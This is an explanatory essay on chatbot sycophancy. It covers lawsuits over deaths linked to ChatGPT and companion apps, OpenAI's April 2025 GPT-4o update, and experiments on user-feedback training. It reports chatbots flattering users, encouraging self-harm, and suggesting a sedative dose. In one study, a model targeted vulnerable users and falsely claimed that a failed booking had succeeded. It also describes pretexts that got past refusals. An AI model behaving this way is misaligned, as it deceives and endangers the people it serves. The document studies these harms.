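About two weeks before his death, after mixing drugs, Nelson asked ChatGPT about a symptom and told it not to go into the dangers because "I don't want to worry". It gave a correct possible cause but reassured him that what he felt was normal. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he couldn't have answered without discussing the dangers. Nelson recovered that time. This exchange is the plainest example of conversational deference among the cases from the default period, because the chatbot largely followed his request to leave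 out the dangers.

The family's lawyers' account of the last night differs from the chat log. According to the complaint, ChatGPT suggested a sedative to Nelson unprompted. Matthew Bergman, one of the lawyers, says in Tech Justice Law Project's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that it did so without the most basic warning that the mixture could be fatal. In the log that SFGATE read, Nelson brought up the sedative himself and asked whether it would help with nausea. ChatGPT called the combination dangerous, told him not to take it if he had been drinking, which he had, and then suggested an amount. PPC Land reports that the complaint itself includes an earlier statement by ChatGPT, in the same conversation, that mixing sedatives is how people stop breathing.

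The logged reply is better than the one the lawyers describe, but it is still bad. Smolin said he would never recommend any dose of the sedative to someone in Nelson's position. The difference between the log and the lawyers' account matters for the other cases too, because several of them have almost no source besides the complaint.

OpenAI said Nelson and Carrier had used an older version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, as it had said of Wan. But unlike Wan, Nelson and Carrier were using the version that was current at the time.

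### Companion apps

Companion apps let people talk with a character who acts as a friend or partner, and people generally have to seek them out. OpenAI's staff argued about the risks in 2020, when one such app, Replika, was using the company's technology. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some employees considered it too dangerous, while others thought adults should be free to do what they wanted.

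The earliest widely reported death involved Chai, an app with many chatbot characters. A Belgian man in his thirties had become extremely anxious about climate change, and in early 2023 he spent six weeks talking with a Chai character named Eliza. He died by suicide. His widow gave the chat logs to the press, and they reportedly show the chatbot encouraging his belief that AI would save the planet if he sacrificed himself. Chai's founder acknowledged the incident and said the company was working on the model's safety.

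Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. He had become deeply attached to a chatbot on Character.AI that played Daenerys Targaryen, a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued, alleging that he became increasingly isolated and that the chatbot urged him to come home to it after he had spoken of suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. The parties settled in January 2026, so no court will decide whether the chatbot caused his death.

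Both users had chosen their chatbot more actively than Raine or Carrier had. They picked an app made for companionship, and Setzer picked a particular character on it. They could have used a general-purpose chatbot instead, because ChatGPT had been public since November 2022. But neither is reported to have turned down a newer and safer version of the app, so neither chose an older model the way Gordon did. Setzer was also 14, and a child's choice of companion deserves much less weight than an adult's.

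The companion cases also resemble Gordon's in that he, Setzer and the Belgian man were each attached to a particular character with its own name and manner. Someone with that kind of attachment isn't really comparing products, and he may have little interest in a safer chatbot if it isn't the same character. That would help explain why Gordon tried GPT-5 for only a few days.

### Models with fewer restrictions

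There is little documented harm to people who chose a model because it had fewer restrictions. The closest case involves harm to someone other than the user. Tristan Roberts, an 18-year-old in Wales, murdered his mother in October 2025 after asking the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot about killing. The chatbot refused at first but answered once he claimed to be writing a book about serial killers. The refusal makes it less likely that he chose DeepSeek for its loose rules, though he may have known that it would eventually answer.

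People who wanted answers that ChatGPT was meant to refuse often got them without switching to another chatbot. SFGATE describes a lawsuit over a 17-year-old who was refused an answer, gave an innocent explanation and then got one. OpenAI says Raine got past ChatGPT's warnings by pretending to ask on behalf of a fictional character. If a pretext is enough to get an answer, a person in crisis has little reason to look for a more permissive model.

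The lack of cases may also reflect where people look for them. Anyone can download a model with its safeguards removed and run it on their own computer. No company then has a log of the conversations, and a bereaved family may have nobody obvious to sue. Such harm could be fairly common and still rarely appear in court records or the press.

### The cases by degree of choice

The cases in the table range from people who used the default chatbot to people who used GPT-4o after its replacement was available. Claims from complaints remain allegations.

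| Case | Model | Degree of choice | Alternative on offer | Harm | Source of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine, April 2025 | GPT-4o | Default | Rival chatbots; no successor yet | Suicide | Complaint with chat logs; OpenAI's reply in court |
| Sam Nelson, May 2025 | GPT-4o, after an earlier ChatGPT | Default | Rival chatbots; no successor yet | Fatal accidental overdose | Complaint; logs read by SFGATE |
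| Alice Carrier, July 2025 | GPT-4o, after an earlier ChatGPT | Default | Rival chatbots; no successor yet | Suicide | Complaint |
| Michael Lines, March 2025 | GPT-4o | Default, with a subscription | Specialised models; no successor yet | Delusions and a suicide attempt | Complaint |
| Allan Brooks, May 2025 | GPT-4o | Default; subscribed in the first week | Rival chatbots, including Gemini, which he later used | Three weeks of delusion; financial and reputational loss | Complaint; full transcript |
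| Stein-Erik Soelberg, August 2025 | GPT-4o | Default, after comparing chatbots | Rival chatbots; no successor yet | Killing of Suzanne Adams; suicide | Complaint; chats he posted himself |
| Belgian man, 2023 | Chai's Eliza | Sought out a companion app | General-purpose chatbots | Suicide | Chat logs from his widow |
| Sewell Setzer III, February 2024 | Character.AI | Sought out an app and a character, aged 14 | General-purpose chatbots | Suicide | Complaint, settled in January 2026 |
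| Bowen Wan, February 2026 | GPT-4o, according to the complaint | Probably selected it; reasons unknown | GPT-5 and its successors | Death from epilepsy after stopping medication | Complaint; transcripts read by the New York Times |
| Austin Gordon, autumn 2025 | GPT-4o, perhaps with some replies from GPT-5 Instant | Returned to it after trying GPT-5 | GPT-5 | Suicide | Complaint; transcript read by Futurism |

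## How did user approval make ChatGPT more sycophantic?

Most of the people in these cases used GPT-4o because ChatGPT gave it to them, so their own choice of model can't explain how it behaved. Other users' preferences may help explain it. OpenAI trained GPT-4o partly on which replies people liked and chose between new versions partly by which one people came back to. The update of 25 April 2025 is the best-documented example, because OpenAI published an account of what went wrong and employees later described the decision to reporters.

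### How reward signals shape a model

A company usually builds a chatbot in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from examples of good replies. User approval mostly enters in the next stage, reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists several types of score, called reward signals, that the company combines, including whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight on each signal affects how the finished model behaves.

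As an example with invented numbers, suppose someone asks ChatGPT about a weak business plan. An honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal, which covers accuracy and helpfulness, and 0.6 on user approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on approval. If approval has a share *w* of the total weight, the honest reply's combined score is 0.8 − 0.2*w* and the flattering reply's is 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering reply therefore scores higher when approval has more than 40% of the weight.

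Training makes higher-scoring replies more likely, but doesn't simply switch the model to the winning one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version in which a reply's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the reply's score and *β* measures how strongly training favours higher-scoring replies. The last column of the table applies this formula to the invented scores, with *β* set at 50 and a model that originally flattered 10% of the time.

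| Weight on approval | Honest reply's score | Flattering reply's score | Flattering replies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 1% |
| 40% | 0.72 | 0.72 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.75 | 58% |

A modest change in the weights can therefore turn a model that almost never flatters into one that usually does, even though the honest reply still scores well. The formula also implies that training can only amplify a tendency the model already has. If the original model never flattered anyone, every value in the last column would be zero.

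### What changed in April 2025

Long before that April, OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of slightly different answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day, according to a Wall Street Journal article, *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*. Staff called the method LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users liked them. Engineers kept using these signals in later updates, although some colleagues had warned against overusing them. People inside the company credited GPT-4o with contributing to large jumps in ChatGPT's daily users in 2024 and 2025, To Vima reports.

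The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. A thumbs-up is harder to interpret. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) wonders who regularly gives one and isn't surprised that thumbs-ups are associated with replies that bait people into engaging. He infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' ratings, and that this model was too easy to exploit. He argues that when training uses several rewards, it increases whichever is simplest.

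OpenAI says the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". This corresponds to moving down the table in the invented example. The company didn't give the actual weights, so outsiders can't tell how much their balance changed.

The thumbs signal is the most likely cause, but OpenAI doesn't separate its effect from those of the other changes in its public account. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of each user and added fresher data. OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own and that any of them might have contributed. But according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the teams that investigated concluded that the company had given too much weight to exchanges users liked.

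Memory may also have contributed. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a short profile of the user just before a message that invited undue agreement. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by 7 percentage points on average and by 21 for GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

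### Why OpenAI released HH

User approval also influenced which version OpenAI released. For the April update, engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and then ran A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure for the ChatGPT team.

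The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for the chatbot's tone, also tried HH and thought it felt off. They found it too eager to keep conversations going and too extravagant in its praise of users. Three employees told the reporters that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says that hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. These accounts could both be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing. But they differ on whether staff had identified sycophancy before the company released HH or had only sensed that something was wrong.

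The people who objected had no figures to counter the A/B results. OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy, but the company's release process included no test for it, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. OpenAI released HH because the users who tried it had responded well, and a week later it said this was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was a poor check on this update because OpenAI had just trained the model to get thumbs-ups, and the test measured thumbs feedback along with side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and then do well in a test that counts the same ratings. Picking the best-liked of several candidate models pushes further toward flattery. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that choosing the highest-scoring of several replies amplifies any trait that is overrepresented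 among the top scorers, and choosing among models should work similarly.

### The rollback to GG

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started almost immediately. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) describes a screenshot in which a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly powerful". Late on Sunday the company tried to limit the damage by changing the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

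That version, known as GG, dated from late March. OpenAI described it as having "more balanced responses", but on the Sunday of the rollback decision Altman had written that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates were too sycophantic and annoying. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that these updates included GG. Altman had also agreed on 25 April, the day OpenAI finished releasing HH, that the model had felt "yes-man like lately", according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). The word "lately" suggests that the fault was more than a day old.

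An earlier sign came in March, when Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. OpenAI nevertheless kept GG because it didn't want to lose the version's gains in maths, science and coding. Allan Brooks's delusion began about a week after the company restored GG.

The A/B testers had liked HH, but many public users hated it. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, guessed that people prefer flattery when they compare two answers side by side but tire of it when it is everywhere. Her guess fits the side-by-side results but not the testers' tendency to come back daily. The groups may also have differed. OpenAI ran its test on a small number of users and looked at averages, while the complaints came from its most vocal customers, who could see one another's screenshots.

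OpenAI was following user preferences both when it released HH and when it withdrew it. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". But the complaints that ended HH were also limited protection, because they came from people who noticed the flattery and disliked it. A person who believed the flattery had no reason to complain, and GG, which flattered less conspicuously, stayed in service.

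### How far human preferences favour agreement

Researchers had linked sycophancy to human feedback years earlier. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) traces the worry to Ajeya Cotra, who suggested in 2021 that models trained on human judgments might learn to give flawed answers that appeal to their judges. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues showed that models trained this way tended to match their answers to the views of users who had introduced themselves. Neither Cotra's suggestion nor this result showed that people's preferences caused sycophancy.

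Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of replies that people had compared for Anthropic. They labelled each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected which reply people chose. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of a person's choice. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, but no single feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points.

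They also examined the scoring model that Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2. The scoring model rated a persuasive reply endorsing a user's misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the error usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Training a chatbot to score well on this model increased some kinds of sycophancy, while using the model to pick the best of several replies reduced others.

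Shapira and colleagues later found similarly mixed effects. They gave publicly available scoring models questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer, together with 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on 30 to 40% of the questions. Selecting the top-scoring reply increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. Training on human preferences can therefore make a model more honest on most questions and more sycophantic on a substantial minority.

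The preference for agreement also depends on who is judging. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, most of them at Meta, compared three collections of human ratings. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and only 1.5 in a collection designed to represent diverse values. Much of this preference came from cases where the user was right.

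But when users made unsound moral or interpersonal claims, the difference was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in the diverse collection. On Chatbot Arena it also rose with the stakes, from 7.8 to 16.3 points. Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own questions, as ChatGPT users do when they give thumbs feedback. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder quoted by Lambert, thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the reply. Shapira and colleagues make the same conjecture, reasoning that such a judge may share the mistake in the question. The three collections also differ in other ways, so the contrast between them supports this idea but doesn't prove it.

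*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes this explanation, arguing that sycophancy arises mainly in pre-training and supervised fine-tuning. Sharma and colleagues had also found that Claude 2 was sycophantic before reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that user ratings are not the original source of sycophancy. It is weaker evidence about the April update, because it doesn't explain why that version of GPT-4o flattered users more than one released a few weeks earlier. OpenAI attributes the difference to changes that included the new reward signal, and such a signal would amplify an existing tendency to flatter.

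### What happens when researchers train on user feedback

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that train models on users' approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After each round, the researchers trained the model on those ratings, had the new version talk with simulated users, and repeated the process.

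The experiments covered four settings. In therapy conversations, users wanted support for something harmful, such as returning to drugs, and rewarded the model for giving it. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging them to do it. In conversations about politics, it learned to agree even with extreme views. When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the drawbacks, because in this simulation users who went ahead enjoyed themselves and gave better ratings. When a booking tool failed, the model claimed the booking had succeeded.

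The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful support. The model learned to recognise these users from background details and gave them harmful support, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The details initially implied that the vulnerable users were gullible, but the effect persisted without that hint. The model scored no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a model like this could look safe on average while harming a few people badly. Nobody has shown that GPT-4o targeted users in this way, but an A/B test that reports averages probably wouldn't have revealed it.

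Two remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, barely reduced harmful replies in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more, but in the booking setting, the chatbot stopped lying about the failed booking and began talking users out of the trip instead. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), a later study with a simulated therapy setting, found that safety training can increase or reduce the harm, depending on how researchers design the setting.

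Williams and colleagues simulated all these users and built the weakness into them, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from such ratings, but not how many real people would give them. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that real users were less sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, while simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots. Sycophancy on one side of the human conversations tended to increase it on the other, but in the simulated conversations the chatbot became less sycophantic when the user became more so. Simulations may therefore exaggerate how readily people approve of flattery and fail to reproduce how it builds up over a long conversation.

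Meta ran a comparable experiment on real users, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a model to predict which of the company's chatbot replies would receive a heart, and used its predictions as a reward signal. They then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. In an A/B test with at least a million prompts for each version, hearts rose by 9.7% at a weight of 0.1 and by 28% at 0.3. Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart to begin with, so the larger increase amounts to about 280 extra hearts per million replies.

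The losses were large by comparison. The helpfulness score fell by 4% at the lower weight and 16% at the higher one, and safety scores also fell. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, the uses closest to those in the GPT-4o cases. The heart predictor also gave lower scores to some appropriate refusals, because people seldom reward a refusal.

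The version with the most weight on hearts also began saying goodbye for no reason. People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model had learned that saying goodbye gets hearts. "Bye" appeared in 2.8% of its replies, up from 0.7%, and it asked about half as many follow-up questions. HH had the opposite fault of trying to keep people talking. Training on approval doesn't always make a chatbot try to prolong conversations, because the result depends on what people are doing when they approve. The experiment measured hearts, so it can't show whether users were better or worse off.

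Removing users' ratings wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model without them, using scores from an AI grader that followed written criteria. They picked 20 worthy-sounding values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, because these seemed likely to encourage agreement. The criteria for social harmony, which another AI model wrote, favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The trained model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies when the grader favoured these values and in 36.9% when it favoured their opposites, a small difference.

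### Why people return to things that don't serve them

Companies commonly assume that people choose what is good for them, and therefore that more use means happier users. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows mathematically how this assumption can fail even when a company cares only about its users' welfare. The paper compares such a company to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping somebody would take it away.

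Their model divides a person into an impulsive self and a reflective self, and treats the reflective self's preferences as the real ones. The person goes through a series of items, such as posts or videos. Each is worth *v* on average to the reflective self, and the time it takes would be worth *W* elsewhere. After each item there is a probability *q* that the reflective self still wants more. There is also a probability *p* that the item grips the impulsive self, which then carries on regardless. The expected number of items in a session is

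*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

and the expected benefit to the reflective self is

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

The first part of each formula covers the time when the person still wants to be there, and the second covers the time when they want to stop but don't.

If *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and nothing grips the impulsive self (*p* = 0), a session lasts five items and has a benefit of five. If the company makes its content more gripping, raising *p* to 0.8, the session lasts nine items but the benefit falls to one. When *p* reaches five-sixths, the session lasts ten items and the benefit is zero. Beyond that point, the person stops visiting. If the company instead makes the content more rewarding, raising *q* to 0.9 and leaving *p* at zero, the session also lasts ten items, but the benefit is ten. A company that sees sessions double in length can't tell from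 that figure whether the benefit has doubled or fallen to zero.

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote about social media, but a chatbot's replies can take the place of posts in their model. A warm reply that ends by offering to continue could raise *p*, while a more useful reply could raise *v* or *q*. Either would lengthen the conversation.

The model gives less reason to distrust return visits, which counted in HH's favour. In the model, a person's reflective self decides whether to visit, so someone who keeps coming back must expect some benefit. That benefit could still be much smaller than it was before, as it is when *p* is 0.8. This reasoning also holds only if people judge correctly, on average, what a visit does for them. Michael Lines, who went back to GPT-4o during a manic episode, probably wasn't judging that well.

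## Do controlled experiments show that people prefer answers that harm them?

Experiments on training show which replies people reward, but they rarely measure how those replies affect people. Several research teams have studied both by randomly assigning participants to a more or less agreeable chatbot, asking how much they liked it, and testing whether their judgement, relationships or mood changed. Most of these experiments found that people prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that challenges them, and some found that the agreeable chatbot left them slightly worse off. The effects are mild, and people don't seem to want more agreement than ordinary chatbots already offer.

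### Advice about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) began *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* by comparing how often 11 language models, including GPT-4o, and human advisers explicitly approved of what somebody had done or planned to do. On requests for personal advice, the human advisers, mostly Reddit users and newspaper columnists, approved 39% of the time. The models' average was 48 percentage points higher. The least approving model was 38 points above the human rate, according to The Decoder.

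The models also often approved of behavior that was harder to defend. The researchers took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of them. They also approved of 47% of a set of potentially harmful actions, which included forging a supervisor's signature. The figures for advice and harmful actions leave out the majority of replies, which gave no explicit verdict. A typical model took a clear side on only 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice.

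Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, meaning they recorded their plans before collecting the data. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four quarrels from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or faulted it. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The journal version added an experiment in which 801 people read replies they believed came from either an AI or a person. The table shows the differences in average answers between people who got sycophantic replies and people who got critical ones.

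| Experiment | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict | Rating of the reply's quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, 804 people | 62% higher | 28% lower | 9% higher |
| Imagined quarrel, reply from "AI" or "person", 801 people | 43% higher | 21% lower | 15% higher |
| Live chat about their own conflict, 800 people | 25% higher | 10% lower | 9% higher |

People who got the sycophantic replies also trusted the chatbot more and, in the first experiment and the live chat, said they were 13% more likely to return to it. The researchers also analysed letters that participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel. Of the letters written after critical replies, 75% contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% of those written after sycophantic ones. Neither the tone (warmer or more mechanical) nor the supposed author changed these effects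 on judgement, although participants trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from flattery. The critical replies may have made people more conciliatory while the sycophantic ones had little effect. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared sycophantic and neutral chatbots in an experiment where 1,099 people discussed conflict scenarios. After one conversation, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less than people who had used the neutral one. This suggests that criticism accounted for some of the difference in the earlier result,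 but it doesn't refute that result, because blame isn't the same as willingness to apologise.

The results are also more clearly harmful in the imagined quarrels than in the live chats. Reddit users had judged the person in each scenario to be wrong, so by that standard participants who became surer they were right were mistaken. Nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts. Cheng and colleagues write in their 2025 preprint that they deliberately asked for ambiguous, fairly low-stakes conflicts, to allow for changes of mind and limit distress. Some participants were presumably in the right and had little to apologise for. The 10% fall in willingness to repair a real conflict is therefore more realistic than the 28% fall in the scenarios, but less clearly a harm.

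### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 participants. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the design. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a version instructed to validate their views, some with a version that questioned them, and some with a version with no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs.

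Iyer (2025) reports in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* that, compared with a control group that didn't discuss politics, the sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and their certainty 4.04 points higher. The disagreeable chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme. Because of this control group, the results show that sycophancy itself moved people, which Cheng and colleagues' comparison couldn't show. However, the chatbot without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, so the finding applies to a chatbot that researchers had told to flatter and may not apply to chatbots people ordinarily use.

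Participants preferred the sycophantic chatbots and chose them over the disagreeable ones. They also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. People who think a flattering adviser is neutral have no reason to discount its advice, so their preference for it is weak evidence of whether they would accept the distortion if they knew about it.

The third experiment separated two parts of a sycophantic reply, the facts that support the user's side and the validation of the user's view. The selective facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, while the validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. People may therefore enjoy one part and be misled by the other. If the same is true of personal advice, a company could remove much of the harm without removing what users like.

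### Trials that lasted for weeks

Austin Gordon and Bowen Wan talked with ChatGPT for years, so an experiment that ends after one conversation could miss most of what matters in cases like theirs. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues ran a four-week trial with 2,028 British adults, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). Participants talked with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B for five to ten minutes every weekday.

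The researchers varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with the user, using five strengths. A relationship-seeking version joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed a personal interest in the user. They did this with a steering vector, a set of numbers that shifts a model's behaviour when added to its internal activity. Adding the vector made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. The researchers also randomly assigned people to personal or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations.

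When a chatbot seeks a relationship with users, its behavior is close to the warmth that subscribers gave as a reason for wanting GPT-4o back. This differs from sycophancy, since a warm chatbot can still disagree.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to four points, partly because people had come to find the colder versions more engaging. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. A company that compared the versions on the first day would have overestimated how much people would enjoy the relationship-seeking ones a month later.

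Attachment changed differently over the month. People who used relationship-seeking versions were six points sadder on average when conversations ended, and the gap grew. They also expressed more interest in having an AI companion in future. In all groups, sadness rose most in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. At the end, 44% of participants spent extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, but overall, people with relationship-seeking versions were no more likely to do so than people with colder ones.

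Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more as they liked it less, which they treat as an early sign of dependency. They found this pattern in 23% of participants, including some who used the colder versions. There was one additional case for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a colder one. Among people who discussed personal topics with a relationship-seeking version, there was one additional case for every 11 people, compared with those who discussed politics with a colder version. The researchers inferred the pattern from trends in people's ratings, so it isn't a clinical diagnosis.

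Despite these signs of attachment, relationship-seeking had no measurable effect on health. After a month, the groups didn't differ in emotional health, which combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, or in social health, which combined loneliness and social connection. The topic mattered slightly more. People who discussed personal matters ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations below that of people who discussed politics. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average, and 0.06 is a very small fraction of it.)

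Even that difference may not mean that personal conversations did harm. Kirk and colleagues also compared both groups with 1,506 people who had talked with the AI only once. The people who discussed politics had improved, while those who discussed personal matters were about the same. This comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the one-conversation group, but it suggests that those who discussed personal matters missed a benefit.

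Ibrahim and colleagues tested sycophancy directly over three weeks, using the November 2024 version of GPT-4o. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about questionable decisions, such as refusing to help someone or neglecting their sleep. All three chatbots used the same model, so the differences between them came from how the researchers had set it up, and the results don't show how harmful GPT-4o's usual behavior was.

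People with the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it, felt better after talking to it and were more willing to act on its advice than people with the neutral one. By the end, they were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask close friends and family. But they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70), even though they spent just as much time with them.

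The difference in satisfaction is small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not differ on two of the main measures, intellectual humility and feeling understood by other people, and sycophancy did not change people's emotional wellbeing. A chatbot that made people feel understood thus had real appeal and did a small social harm, which users would have had trouble tracing to the chatbot.

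The people in these trials used whatever chatbot the researchers gave them. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead recruited 625 people who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They paid participants to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked access to more than 30 assistants. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also saw more people in person. Two weeks after the trial, they were still less lonely than the one-day group. The longer break had no significant effect on emotional state or general wellbeing during the two weeks.

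People who had chosen to use ChatGPT every day became slightly less lonely without it, which is useful evidence against treating voluntary use as proof of benefit. But most of them used it mainly for work, and only 3.2% of their conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. The trial also took away every AI assistant, so we can't tell from it whether one model made people lonelier than another.

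### How much agreement people choose

The experiment most like choosing a model from ChatGPT's menu is another by Ibrahim and colleagues. They had 500 people briefly discuss a personal situation with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, in random order and without labels. Participants then picked the one they would most want to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected from random picks.

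People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to value its objectivity. The researchers didn't follow participants after the choice, so the experiment doesn't show what happened to them afterward. The evidence of lower social satisfaction comes from different people, who couldn't choose their chatbot.

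Most people seem to prefer agreement only up to a point. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful, one had no special instructions, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. In one study, 200 people discussed contested policies with one version. In another, 198 people got feedback on emails they had written.

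In the policy discussions, people rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76 out of five, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary version. They also found it less respectful and less trustworthy. Yet it was the most reliable of the four versions in a separate test, in which a simulated user repeatedly pressed each one to accept a wrong answer. At the end, the accuracy-first version was still right 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic.

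People rated a more reliable chatbot lower, but these results don't show that the chatbots they preferred harmed them. The four groups changed their opinions at about the same rate, and their final emails were equally good. Naveed and Fain's instructions may also have changed the chatbot's tone, so people may have disliked how it disagreed more than the disagreement itself.

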